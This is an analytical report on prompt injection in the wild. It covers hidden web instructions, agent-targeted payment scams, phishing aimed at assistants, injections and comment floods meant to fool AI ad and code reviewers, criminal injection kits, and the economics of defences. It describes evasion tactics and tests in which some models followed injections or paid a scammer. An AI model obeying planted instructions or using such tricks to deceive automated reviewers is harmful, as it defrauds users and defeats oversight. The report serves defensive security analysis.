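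Following the injected instructions usually did little harm in this test. For instance, a model counted as hijacked if it switched to German. In six runs, a model recognised the malicious instruction and followed it anyway. The models had no tools, so the test can't show whether an agent would have sent an email or made a payment. The injections also targeted any AI that might read them, and a criminal who first tested an attack on one product would presumably succeed more often.

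*Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026) tried to observe whether real visitors to a live website would follow hidden instructions. For 11 days in April, the site's pages carried invisible text asking any visiting agent to request a certain web address and give its own name. The site logged 48 requests, excluding setup tests. Because a simple program might fetch the address without following the instructions, the experiment treats a request as fully confirmed only if it identifies both the hidden text and the agent. Even a confirmed request shows only that an agent followed a harmless instruction.

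### Scams aimed at agents that can pay

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes the clearest attempt to take money from agents. A fraudulent website posed as the documentation for a Python library. In hidden text, the scammer told coding agents that they could fix an error by buying a $3 licence, payable by card or cryptocurrency. A buyer who paid in cryptocurrency received a fake licence key. The site showed human programmers the same offer.

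Zscaler built a test agent with a payment tool and no spending limit, and sent it to the site in a sandbox with no real money at risk. The agent paid when it ran on four of the 26 models tested: Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two of Meta's Llama models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had also been the easiest model to attack in the injection contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran.

The scammer would need 50 agents to pay $3 each to cover one month of an attack tool that costs $150 a month. The scammer seems to have been trying to reach more agents. Zscaler linked the site to ten GitHub repositories, each of which led to a similar website.

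Other payment injections are harder to interpret. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described 12 cases in March 2026. One page contained instructions for agents to send $5,000 through PayPal, another to buy running shoes, and a third to make a donation. Unit 42 rates severity by what the author seems to want, so a website instruction for an AI to delete its database is rated "critical" whether or not any agent that reads the page has access to a database.

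*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani's April report for the security company Forcepoint, also describes the $5,000 request. Sewani takes the exact sum and the step-by-step instructions as signs of an attack ready for use. The site may equally have been made as a joke, and neither company reports that anyone paid. The running-shoe site is also on Zscaler's list of sites connected to the fake library. Adding up the companies' findings would therefore count some pages twice.

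Several of Sewani's other examples read more like jokes than crimes. One tells the AI to write a poem about corn, and another to keep repeating the word "cows". A third is labelled "AI funnies", which Sewani suspects is cover in case someone inspects the code. An alleged attempt to steal an access key also tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", which players look for in a popular type of hacking puzzle.

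Criminal intent is clearer in email attacks. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the security company Barracuda analysed a campaign in October that targeted both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. The message looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that rely on a sender's reputation. It included a password-protected attachment and the password, and opening the attachment would lead to stolen credentials or malicious software. Hidden instructions could make the assistant describe the email as legitimate or urgent.

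The assistant in this attack only has to write a misleading summary that its user then acts on. An agent that can't send money or run code is therefore still useful to a criminal if its user trusts what it writes. Barracuda also described an invoice whose hidden text told the assistant to add a fake priority task for changing a supplier's payment details. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was, or whether any assistant had followed the hidden instructions.

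### Attempts to deceive automated reviewers

Some attackers target an AI system because it can block their income. In December 2025, Unit 42 found a page that advertised military-style glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 prompt injections meant to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. Some were in invisible or tiny text, some were in code or in other languages, and some appeared only after the page loaded, when a quick scan might already have finished.

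This is the most elaborate attempt in any of these reports. Whoever built the page probably couldn't see how the reviewer responded, so they tried many methods at once instead of revising one. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on a deployed ad checker.

Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes a similar attempt against the company's own AI reviewers. Cloudflare lets customers run small programs on its network and uses AI to look for abuse. In March 2026, its analysts noticed a program for relaying internet traffic that contained thousands of lines of comments, in several languages, assuring AI reviewers that the code was safe.

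To test whether such comments help attackers, Cloudflare added comments to 100 programs it knew to be malicious or abusive and had seven models review them. One of the cheaper models caught 90% of the original programs but only 67% when as few as 20 comments were added. When comments made up more than a quarter of a file, however, the models caught 99% of the programs, compared with an average of 67.3% when there were none. The comments in the repetitive program that Cloudflare found in March may therefore have made it easier to catch.

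When comments made up less than 1% of the file, the average detection rate fell to 53.3%. Cloudflare treats this as the range where deception works best. File size probably explains some of the drop, though, because 20 comments make up such a small share only when the file is large, and the models did badly on large files. They caught nearly all malicious programs smaller than 500 kilobytes but only 12% to 18% of those over three megabytes, with or without comments. Hiding harmful code in a large, legitimate software library would therefore work better for an attacker than adding comments to persuade the reviewer that the code is safe.

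### Manipulating what AI recommends

Commercial manipulation is much more common than theft in the surveys. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,040 injections that promoted content or products, 502 that demanded positive reviews and 48 that promoted job candidates. Another 542 told the AI to cite a particular source, but nearly all of those came from one website.

Most of the examples are mundane. Unit 42 found hidden instructions to write a glowing review of a spa in Costa Rica and claim that it was better than its competitors. A scam site impersonating a well-known betting platform described itself in its footer as the only trustworthy source. Google saw longer promotional injections that an automated marketing tool seemed to have written. If so, some businesses may be using injection without knowing much about it.

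A business pays almost nothing to add a hidden sentence to its own page, so the attack can be profitable even with a very low success rate. The business also doesn't need to steal anything or move money through accomplices. The user may never notice, because a manipulated spa recommendation looks like any other. Models may also be less prepared for this kind of attack than for theft. In *On Task, Off Track*'s tests, GPT-5.6 Sol was much easier to steer towards an incorrect result than towards a harmful action.

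None of these surveys measures whether shoppers receive different recommendations as a result. The closest evidence is Zscaler's test of a fake website for DeBank, a service that tracks cryptocurrency holdings. The site contained hidden text instructing AI systems to rank it first. When the test agent could also see the official site, none of the 26 models treated the fake one as trustworthy. GPT-5.4 did when the agent had other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when the agent had only the fake page. A model has less to check an advertiser's claims against when recommending a spa, because there is no official source on which spa is best.

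### Confirmed losses

The surveys and case reports contain few signs that anyone lost anything.

| Source | Found in the wild | Evidence that it worked | Loss reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Injections on public web pages | Not tested | None |
| Khodayari and colleagues | 15,387 injections | Models followed 1.6% in summarising tests | Not studied |
| Unit 42 | The scam advertisement and 12 other cases | No known success against advertisement checkers | None |
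| Sewani | Ten injections | Not tested | None |
| Cloudflare | Programs with notes to AI reviewers | Cloudflare's own notes misled some models | None |
| Zscaler | A payment scam and a fake DeBank site | In tests, 4 of 26 models paid and 2 of 26 trusted the fake site | None tied to the scams |
| Mascellino | An email aimed at a person and an assistant | None reported | None |

The scammer's cryptocurrency wallet in the fake-library case had received payments, but they were larger than the price of the licence, and Zscaler thinks they may come from earlier attacks. Zscaler describes its test results as "measurable real-world impact", although they came from its own agent in a sandbox.

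Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (2026), an article on email attacks against companies' AI systems, reported a handful of confirmed victims as of May 2026.

The true number could be much higher. A successful injection may leave the user with a normal-looking answer, as contestants had to ensure in most of Dziemian and colleagues' scenarios. Someone who later finds money missing may blame a stolen password. Companies also have reasons to keep quiet about attacks on their own systems. But security vendors have a strong incentive to publicise a dramatic loss, with the victim's name removed if necessary. So many of them published test results instead that well-documented losses were probably still hard to find.

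### The market for injection tools

Proofpoint reported in July 2026 that the tools advertised on criminal forums, which start at about $150 a month, produce bait in the form of emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages.

The email tool hides instructions in white text on a white background. The PDF tool can put its instructions inside an ordinary-looking confidentiality agreement, and antivirus scanners did not flag one such file. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would read the text where the PDF tool placed it, which suggests that the sellers are still experimenting.

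The calendar tool looks more practical. Some calendars add invitations before the user accepts them, so an assistant that summarises the day's meetings may read the injection without any action by the user. In Proofpoint's example, the hidden text contains instructions for the assistant to upload financial data and then delete the instructions. Sellers were also planning to put injections in online advertisements, which would reach agents through websites that the attacker doesn't own.

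An advertisement doesn't show that the product works, because the seller earns the subscription whether or not the buyer ever hijacks an agent. Proofpoint had not seen criminals use these techniques regularly or on a large scale. It saw little reason yet for them to stop targeting people, but expected more of them to switch to AI applications as companies deployed more that were worth attacking.

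### What the searches miss

Searching for known phrases mostly finds injections that use them. Sewani's team searched for four phrases, all variations on telling a model to ignore its instructions or addressing it as a language model. Khodayari and colleagues used a much longer list of similar wording taken from earlier research. They report that 99% of the injections they found tried to replace the model's task outright. The search method partly explains that figure, because many of the listed phrases are commands to do exactly that, and an injection that only stated a false fact would not match.

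The bias is worst for skilled attackers, who have good reason to avoid well-known phrases. Several of the tricks on the scam advertisement page, such as inserting invisible characters and splitting a command into pieces, are meant to defeat this kind of search. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss injections in images and most of those in languages other than English. A website can also show an injection to AI agents and a clean page to everyone else, including Common Crawl. The researchers therefore present their count as a minimum.

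Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login, including most social media, which Google has set aside for a separate study. It contains no private email either, although email is where an injection can most easily reach an agent with access to valuable files. Three of the four kinds of bait that Proofpoint saw for sale would normally arrive by email. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) reported malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails as early as July 2025, but there is no equivalent of Common Crawl for inboxes, so nobody outside the email and security companies can estimate how common such emails are.

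Most of the case reports come from companies that sell protection, which gives them a motive to find threats and describe them in alarming terms. Some reports end with a description of the product that blocks the attack. Sewani argues that shared templates suggest organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Khodayari and colleagues, who found far more reuse, say that their data don't show coordination. People copying a well-known phrase from the internet would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and noted that neither team had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

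Google, by contrast, sells AI agents, so it benefits if the public thinks attacks on them are crude, although its survey predicts that the attacks will become more common and more sophisticated. Khodayari and colleagues have no product to sell and give the most complete account of their methods, but their snapshot dates from October 2025, before many of the agents now in use were released.

### Deterred or not interested

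The injections in these surveys are far cruder than those that contestants and lab attackers write. This may be because defences are good enough to discourage serious attackers, or because agents do not yet offer enough to attract them. Developers can treat the lack of incidents as evidence that their defences work against outsiders only if serious attackers have tried and given up.

The timing suggests that defences were not what deterred criminals. Agents were easy to hijack in 2025, as the large contest that spring showed, so if low odds of success had been keeping criminals away, attacks should have been common that year. Yet Khodayari and colleagues found almost no attempts at data theft that October, and Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the theft techniques researchers had published during the year. Criminals may need more time to learn new methods, but such a delay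 would not be evidence that defences deterred them.

Attackers also show little sign of adapting. Khodayari and colleagues checked the Internet Archive for older copies of the pages and found that, of those with a copy from a year earlier, 65.8% already contained an injection then. Attackers who kept failing against improved models would probably change, move or remove the text, but most apparently wrote an injection once and left it there.

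Most of the injections on the web address any AI that reads them. Headers naming ChatGPT or OpenAI each appeared only 19 times in the whole collection, so few authors seem to have compared products and chosen one. If defences were deterring attackers, we would also expect them to look for weaker targets, such as the four models that paid Zscaler's scammer.

Attackers do make an effort where an AI system or filter already blocks a source of income. The scam advertiser built 24 injections into one page. Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) reports more than a million retail-themed phishing messages with hidden text meant to confuse email filters, not to instruct an assistant. Criminals already know how to hide text from people on a large scale, and could add instructions for an AI agent once they expected to gain from it.

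Some evidence favours deterrence. The closed models followed only 0.6% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues tested, and 22 of the 26 models in Zscaler's test didn't pay. Anyone who tries a standard injection phrase on a leading product will probably see it fail. Some people must have tried this and lost interest, but they can't be counted by searching web pages. Both explanations can be true, because defences reduce what an attacker can expect to earn even when agents have little worth stealing.

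On balance, a shortage of worthwhile targets better explains what was observed on the public web, at least until early 2026. Google gives much the same explanation, saying that attackers weigh costs against benefits, that injection used to seem exotic and difficult, and that hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out a harmful action reliably. This unreliability was due more to the weakness of early agents than to the strength of their defences, and it disappears as agents improve.

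For email, there is too little evidence to tell whether defences are deterring attackers or attackers simply have better options. The companies that run mail services and AI assistants could settle this by comparing products with similar numbers of users and similar access to money and files. If attackers concentrated on the products with weaker defences, that would be good evidence of deterrence. If they ignored strong and weak products alike, that would suggest they still had better options elsewhere.

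## What keeps outside attacks expensive, and for how long

On the public web, a shortage of worthwhile targets has probably protected agents more than their defences have. That protection will shrink as agents gain access to more money and files. Developers can still make attacks unprofitable by training the model, limiting what a hijacked agent can do, banning attackers' accounts or repairing weaknesses quickly.

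Each of these measures changes a different part of the profit condition. Suppose an attacker rents a $150 tool for a month and reaches 5,000 agents, 4% of the attacks succeed, and each success brings in $5. The table shows the effect of the developer changing one thing tenfold. Every figure except the tool's price is invented.

| Measure | What changes | Income | Cost | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
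| None | | $1,000 | $150 | $850 |
| Model training | The success rate falls from 4% to 0.4% | $100 | $150 | −$50 |
| Limits on permissions | A success brings in 50 cents instead of $5 | $100 | $150 | −$50 |
| Fast repair | The attack works for 3 days instead of 30 | $100 | $150 | −$50 |
| Monitoring and bans | The attacker's costs rise tenfold | $1,000 | $1,500 | −$500 |

Training, permission limits and fast repair each cut the attacker's income by the same factor, and their effects multiply when combined, so training and permission limits together would reduce the income to $10. A tenfold rise in costs is less realistic for a mass mailer, who needs an account with the developer only to rehearse the attack.

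### Training the model

Training has the best public evidence of the four because a developer can attack two versions of a model in the same way and compare the results. Besides the figures for GPT-Red's own attacks, The Hacker News (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying its latest model scored above 97% on several indirect injection benchmarks for developer tools and browsing. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and Yin and colleagues' attacker did far better against other models in the GPT-5.6 family.

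The protection also depends on which model version a customer uses. Wallace and colleagues replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on a range of GPT models, and the attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models. A business that keeps its agent on an old model, perhaps because it has already tested its software with that version, doesn't benefit from later training.

This measure can make an agent so cautious that it abandons legitimate work. In He and colleagues' experiments, the Llama-8B model finished less than half as many clean tasks after supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI tries to limit this problem by rewarding defenders only when they finish the user's task, and by testing for overrefusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests.

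### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

A prompt injection can't make an agent empty a bank account that the agent can't log in to. OpenAI offers Atlas users a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without access to their accounts, and recommends it whenever a task doesn't need a login. It also designed the agent to ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as buying something or sending an email.

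OpenAI's account gives no figures for how many attacks these limits stop. Withholding a login hardly needs figures to justify it, but a confirmation request works only if the user reads it and recognises that something is wrong. If an agent meets an injection in one task out of 10,000 and asks for approval once per task, its user approves 9,999 harmless requests for every malicious one, and will probably stop reading them long before the malicious one arrives. Zenity's attack on Claude worked in the mode where the assistant is supposed to ask first, which shows that confirmation requests can also fail for technical reasons.

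Some attacks never trigger a request. In one of Wallace and colleagues' examples, GPT-5.1 was writing a PDF agenda for a children's sports camp, and planted text caused it to include an instruction to wire the fees to the attacker's account. The parents would have sent the money themselves, so a rule about payments by the agent would not have applied. Training did help against this attack, as GPT-5.6 identified the planted text and ignored it.

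Permission limits have the most visible drawbacks for users. An agent in logged-out mode can't sort the user's email, and one that asks for approval before every step saves little time.

### Monitoring and bans

When a developer bans an attacker's account, the attacker has to buy another, and the amount this adds to the cost of a successful attack depends on the success rate. Suppose an account costs $10 and lasts for 20 attempts, which adds 50 cents to the cost of each attempt. At a 4% success rate, an attacker needs 25 attempts per success on average and spends $12.50 on accounts. At 0.05%, the attacker needs 2,000 attempts and 100 accounts, which cost $1,000. Bans are therefore a much stronger defence when training has already made the model hard to hijack.

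Criminals can apparently buy replacement accounts fairly easily. *AI in the underground*, the security company Sophos' survey of criminal forums in 2026, describes sellers offering shared accounts and brokered keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. A key is a credential that lets a program use a paid model. Two of the sellers were new to these markets, yet their posts quickly drew interest and endorsements. Forum members also promoted a hacking assistant that runs entirely on the user's own computer, so there is no account to ban.

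OpenAI has described how it defends Atlas, and Google how it defends Workspace, but neither description covers how many accounts the company has closed for injection attempts or how soon it caught them. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell whether a determined attacker gets 20 attempts per account or 20,000.

Monitoring subjects honest users to false alarms and loss of privacy. If one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker and the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, it flags about 100 honest users for every attacker. Many of them will probably be security researchers, whose experiments look just like an attacker's rehearsals. The developer can investigate before banning anyone, but then someone has to read the flagged conversations.

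### Repairing weaknesses quickly

Gavish describes fast and slow repairs in Google Workspace. A central system sets rules about which tools the assistant may use in sequence, which web addresses it may handle and when it must ask the user. Google can change these rules much faster than it can retrain a model. It can also add a "point fix", such as a rule that blocks text matching a certain pattern. An attacker can often get round a point fix by rewording the injection, so it mainly serves to reduce the damage while Google retrains its defences.

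Suppose an injection costs $300 to find and brings in $50 a day. The attacker breaks even after six days, and loses $150 if the developer blocks the attack after three. Those three days include the time it takes to notice the attack. If the attacker picks fewer victims, earns only $20 a day and goes unnoticed for a month, the same injection makes a profit of $300. Fast repair therefore works best against large campaigns that are easy to notice.

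There is little public evidence on how fast the repairs are. OpenAI calls its process a "rapid response loop" and Gavish says configuration changes are quicker than retraining, but neither says how many hours or days a repair takes. The few outside reports are less encouraging. In July 2026, LayerX's attack still worked on most of the AI browsers whose makers LayerX had notified.

A hurried fix may block harmless material for users. A rule against the wording of a known injection would also block a warning about that injection from a company's own security team. Retraining avoids some of this, but the new model may behave differently in tasks unrelated to security.

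### Learning from outside attacks

A developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about, so OpenAI and Google try to feed outside attacks into the same process they use for attacks they find themselves.

OpenAI looks for attacks across its products worldwide and emulates the techniques it sees. GPT-Red should help with this, because Wallace and colleagues could steer it with a few examples or general guidance about a strategy. Given one real injection, it could presumably write many variants for the model to train on. OpenAI hasn't said how many outside attacks have gone through this process.

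OpenAI has also worked with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had unusual access. During tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, with far more explanation than would ever come with a criminal's discoveries. The two teams met about weekly, and OpenAI built special configurations to help the institute test. Some reports led to ordinary engineering fixes, some to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training of its classifiers.

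Google adds outside attacks to the same catalogue as its own discoveries. Some come from live hacking events where, according to Gavish, invited researchers attack features before release. Staff reproduce each new attack, check whether it is a duplicate, classify it by technique and impact, and assign someone to deal with it. Google divides the variants it generates into a training set and a validation set, so it can test its defences on examples not used in training.

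Gavish doesn't say whether Google holds back every variant of some attacks or lets variants of the same attack fall on both sides of the division, which would make that test much easier.

Google should also know from its check for duplicates what share of the flaws bounty hunters report had already been found by its own testers, but its account doesn't include that figure.

### Where the next dollar should go

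In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a simple model of how much to spend on security. An organisation will lose $L$ if attackers get in, and without further spending the chance of that is $v$, so its expected loss is $vL$. Spending $z$ on security lowers the chance to $S(z)$. The net benefit is

$$[v-S(z)]L-z.$$

The organisation should keep spending until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar. For the kinds of function $S$ that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best amount to spend is at most $1/e$ of the expected loss, or about 37%.

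The model assumes the organisation makes one decision, treats a small chance of a large loss the same as a guaranteed loss of equal expected value, and gets less benefit from each further dollar it spends on security. It also assumes the size of the loss is fixed and attackers don't react to the defence. Later researchers found functions for which the best amount to spend is half the expected loss, or all of it, so 37% is not a universal limit.

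For a developer, the useful part is comparing the return on one more dollar across different uses. Suppose injections would cost a product's users $10 million a year, and spending $z$ million dollars on automated attack search and training cuts this to $10/(1+z)$ million. The first million saves $5 million, the second $1.67 million and the third only $0.83 million, which is less than it costs.

After the developer spends the first $1 million, $5 million of expected loss remains. The developer could buy more search, or pay for bounties, which remove 40% of the remaining loss because they bring in strategies the search missed. It could also make the agent ask for approval before every important action. This halves the loss but produces 100 million requests a year, which take up $2.78 million of users' time at five seconds each and $20 an hour. Or it could have the agent ask only about payments,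 which account for a tenth of the requests and four-fifths of the benefit.

| Next step | Cost | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| A second million of search | $1 million | $1.67 million |
| A million in bounties | $1 million | $2 million |
| Approval for every important action | $2.78 million of users' time | $2.5 million |
| Approval for payments only | $0.28 million of users' time | $2 million |

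More search would save more than it costs here, but bounties or narrower permissions would be a better use of the money. Asking about every action would have been worthwhile before the developer trained the model, when it would have prevented $5 million of losses, but it isn't worthwhile once training has removed half the danger. In general, additional search is worth less than a bounty when the lab attacker mostly finds variations on strategies it already knows, and less than narrower permissions when a few kinds of action cause most of the harm.

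Outsiders don't know any of the numbers needed for this calculation: how many agents meet an injection each year, how much a user loses in a hijacking, how much another month of GPT-Red lowers the success rate of attacks by people outside OpenAI, how much the laboratory's discoveries overlap with those of bounty hunters, and how much time users spend on approvals. The developer could measure some of these, but even it can't observe losses that users never connect with their agent.

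The assumption about attackers is least realistic for injections. If attackers switch to another easy strategy when training removes one, the first million spent on search may save almost nothing. The fifth may save a great deal, because by then no easy strategies are left. A developer that judged search by a small trial could therefore stop too soon.

A developer may also count different losses. Users suffer most of the harm from a stolen file and spend the time on approvals. A company that counts only its own expenses might spend too little on search and ask for approval too often, because each request costs it almost nothing until annoyed customers leave.

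### What falling AI prices do to a fixed budget

The AI that an outsider needs is quickly getting cheaper. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents per question.

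If the cost of searching for attacks fell at the same rate, $1,000 would buy as much searching in a year's time as $13,000 buys now, and as much as $169,000 buys now in two years' time. A search that costs $1 million today would cost $77,000 after one year, $5,900 after two and about $455 after three. For a price that falls by a factor of $f$ each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of $R$ is

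$$t=\frac{\ln R}{\ln f}.$$

A thousandfold fall takes 2.7 years at Epoch's rate. Other estimates are slower. *The Price of Progress*, a November 2025 study, puts the annual fall at five- to tenfold. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a quality-adjusted index from posted prices for 3,208 models. Prices in that index roughly halved each year, but the cost per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper.

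| Estimate | Fall per year | Time for a thousandfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13-fold | 2.7 years |
| Roodman and Bye, two years after a model first reaches the score | 4.7-fold | 4.5 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 5- to 10-fold | 3.0 to 4.3 years |
| Zhu, adjusted for quality | 2.1-fold | 9.5 years |
| Zhu, per completed task | None | Not on this trend |

The studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Epoch looks for the cheapest model that reaches a given score, while Zhu estimates how prices change across the market for a given quality. Epoch's approach may fit attackers better, because an attacker can choose the cheapest suitable model. But when Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, compared with an estimated fall of only 0.73. Any figure that relies on benchmarks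 is similarly uncertain.

### Why attacks may get cheaper more slowly

The model that an attacker wants to hijack keeps changing, unlike a benchmark question, which stays the same. OpenAI announced GPT-Red and the robustness of GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and by mid-November researchers were testing GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. An outsider who waits a year for a cheaper automated attacker will therefore face a different target.

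The attacker also has to pay to run that target. Suppose each attempt costs one cent for the model that writes the injection and ten cents for the agent that receives it. If the first model becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls by only 8%, from 11 cents to about 10.1. The agent may not get cheaper in the same way, because the attacker can't replace it with a cheaper model of equal ability. *The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the newest models became 3 to 18 times more expensive to run each year, even as any fixed level of performance became cheaper.

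Attackers have other expenses that AI prices don't affect, such as delivering the injection and turning access into money. If an attacker spends $150 a month, $100 of it on AI, and the AI cost falls 13-fold, the total falls to about $58, or by a factor of 2.6.

Writing injections is also a different skill from answering science questions, and costs have fallen at different rates for different skills. Roodman and Bye found that costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year for game puzzles and 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics, though they describe benchmarks as an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that costs on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, barely changed for about a year and then dropped sharply in mid-2026. Attack costs could follow the same pattern, and a developer that saw no change for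 a year might wrongly conclude that its defence was working.

### What outsiders can get and what the laboratory keeps

Outsiders don't have to build their tools from scratch. Academic groups have published three systems that Wallace and colleagues list as related work: PISmith; MUZZLE, which attacks web agents and adapts to their responses; and AgentXploit, which tests agents without access to their internals. OpenAI's paper also prints examples of GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 resists these attacks, but they worked on older models.

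Outsiders can download an open-weight model, modify it so that it never refuses for policy reasons, and use it to search for attacks without any company being able to monitor them. Epoch AI reported in a review of its 2025 findings that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models on several general measures. The gap may have widened since then, because Stanford HAI (2026) found that closed models' lead over open ones grew again in 2025 after nearly disappearing the year before.

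On OpenAI's ten data-theft tasks, an ordinary GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red until the tasks became hard. If Epoch's finding still holds, and if general ability is a fair guide to skill at writing attacks, outsiders could run something comparable to GPT-5.5 at home about a year after its release. Easy attacks would then cost them little more than electricity and the queries to the target, but hard ones would still require a specially trained model or a skilled person.

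The laboratory's advantages will shrink at different speeds, and its cheaper computing power will probably be the first to go. A developer runs its own models at cost, while outsiders pay the retail price. If that price were four times the cost, an outsider could close the gap in under seven months at Epoch's rate, provided the target stayed the same. An outsider using an open model on borrowed or stolen hardware might not pay the retail price.

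The size of the laboratory's budget matters more. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, and Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If both developers kept spending the same share of their computing budgets on attack search, and search costs fell 13-fold a year for developers and attackers alike, Anthropic could buy 52 times as much search each year as the year before, and OpenAI 39 times as much. An attacker with a fixed budget could buy only 13 times as much, and would fall further behind. Sophos describes the criminals in its survey as short of both money and expertise, and one forum member offered $50 prizes for useful tools.

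But a growing lead in search power doesn't guarantee a growing lead in security. In Anderson's example, a defender with 10,000 times the attacker's resources still missed nearly all the bugs the attacker found. If a product has many weaknesses, cheaper search mainly lets more outsiders find one each. The laboratory will usually find them first if there are only a few, and extra computing power will help it stay ahead.

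Outsiders can't buy private access from the company at any price, though they could get some of the same information through a leak or by studying an open model that behaves similarly. This advantage is likely to last as long as developers keep the model's reasoning hidden. Its value is harder to judge, because no published experiment compares GPT-Red with a copy that sees only what a customer sees.

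Keeping the attacker internal also helps for a limited time. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI won't release GPT-Red, so outsiders have to train their own. Epoch's price trend covers running models, not training them, so it doesn't show how fast training an attacker will get cheaper. But outsiders may not need one as strong as GPT-Red, since Yin and colleagues' small attacker often hijacked GPT-5.6 Luna.

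How long the lead lasts therefore depends on whether the defence keeps changing. If the developer retrains the model every few months, an outsider has to repeat much of the search each time, and the developer can use its larger budget and private access in every round. If a customer leaves a model in place for two years, the outsider can use every attack published in that time, and the cost of an attack would also fall 169-fold if it followed Epoch's trend.
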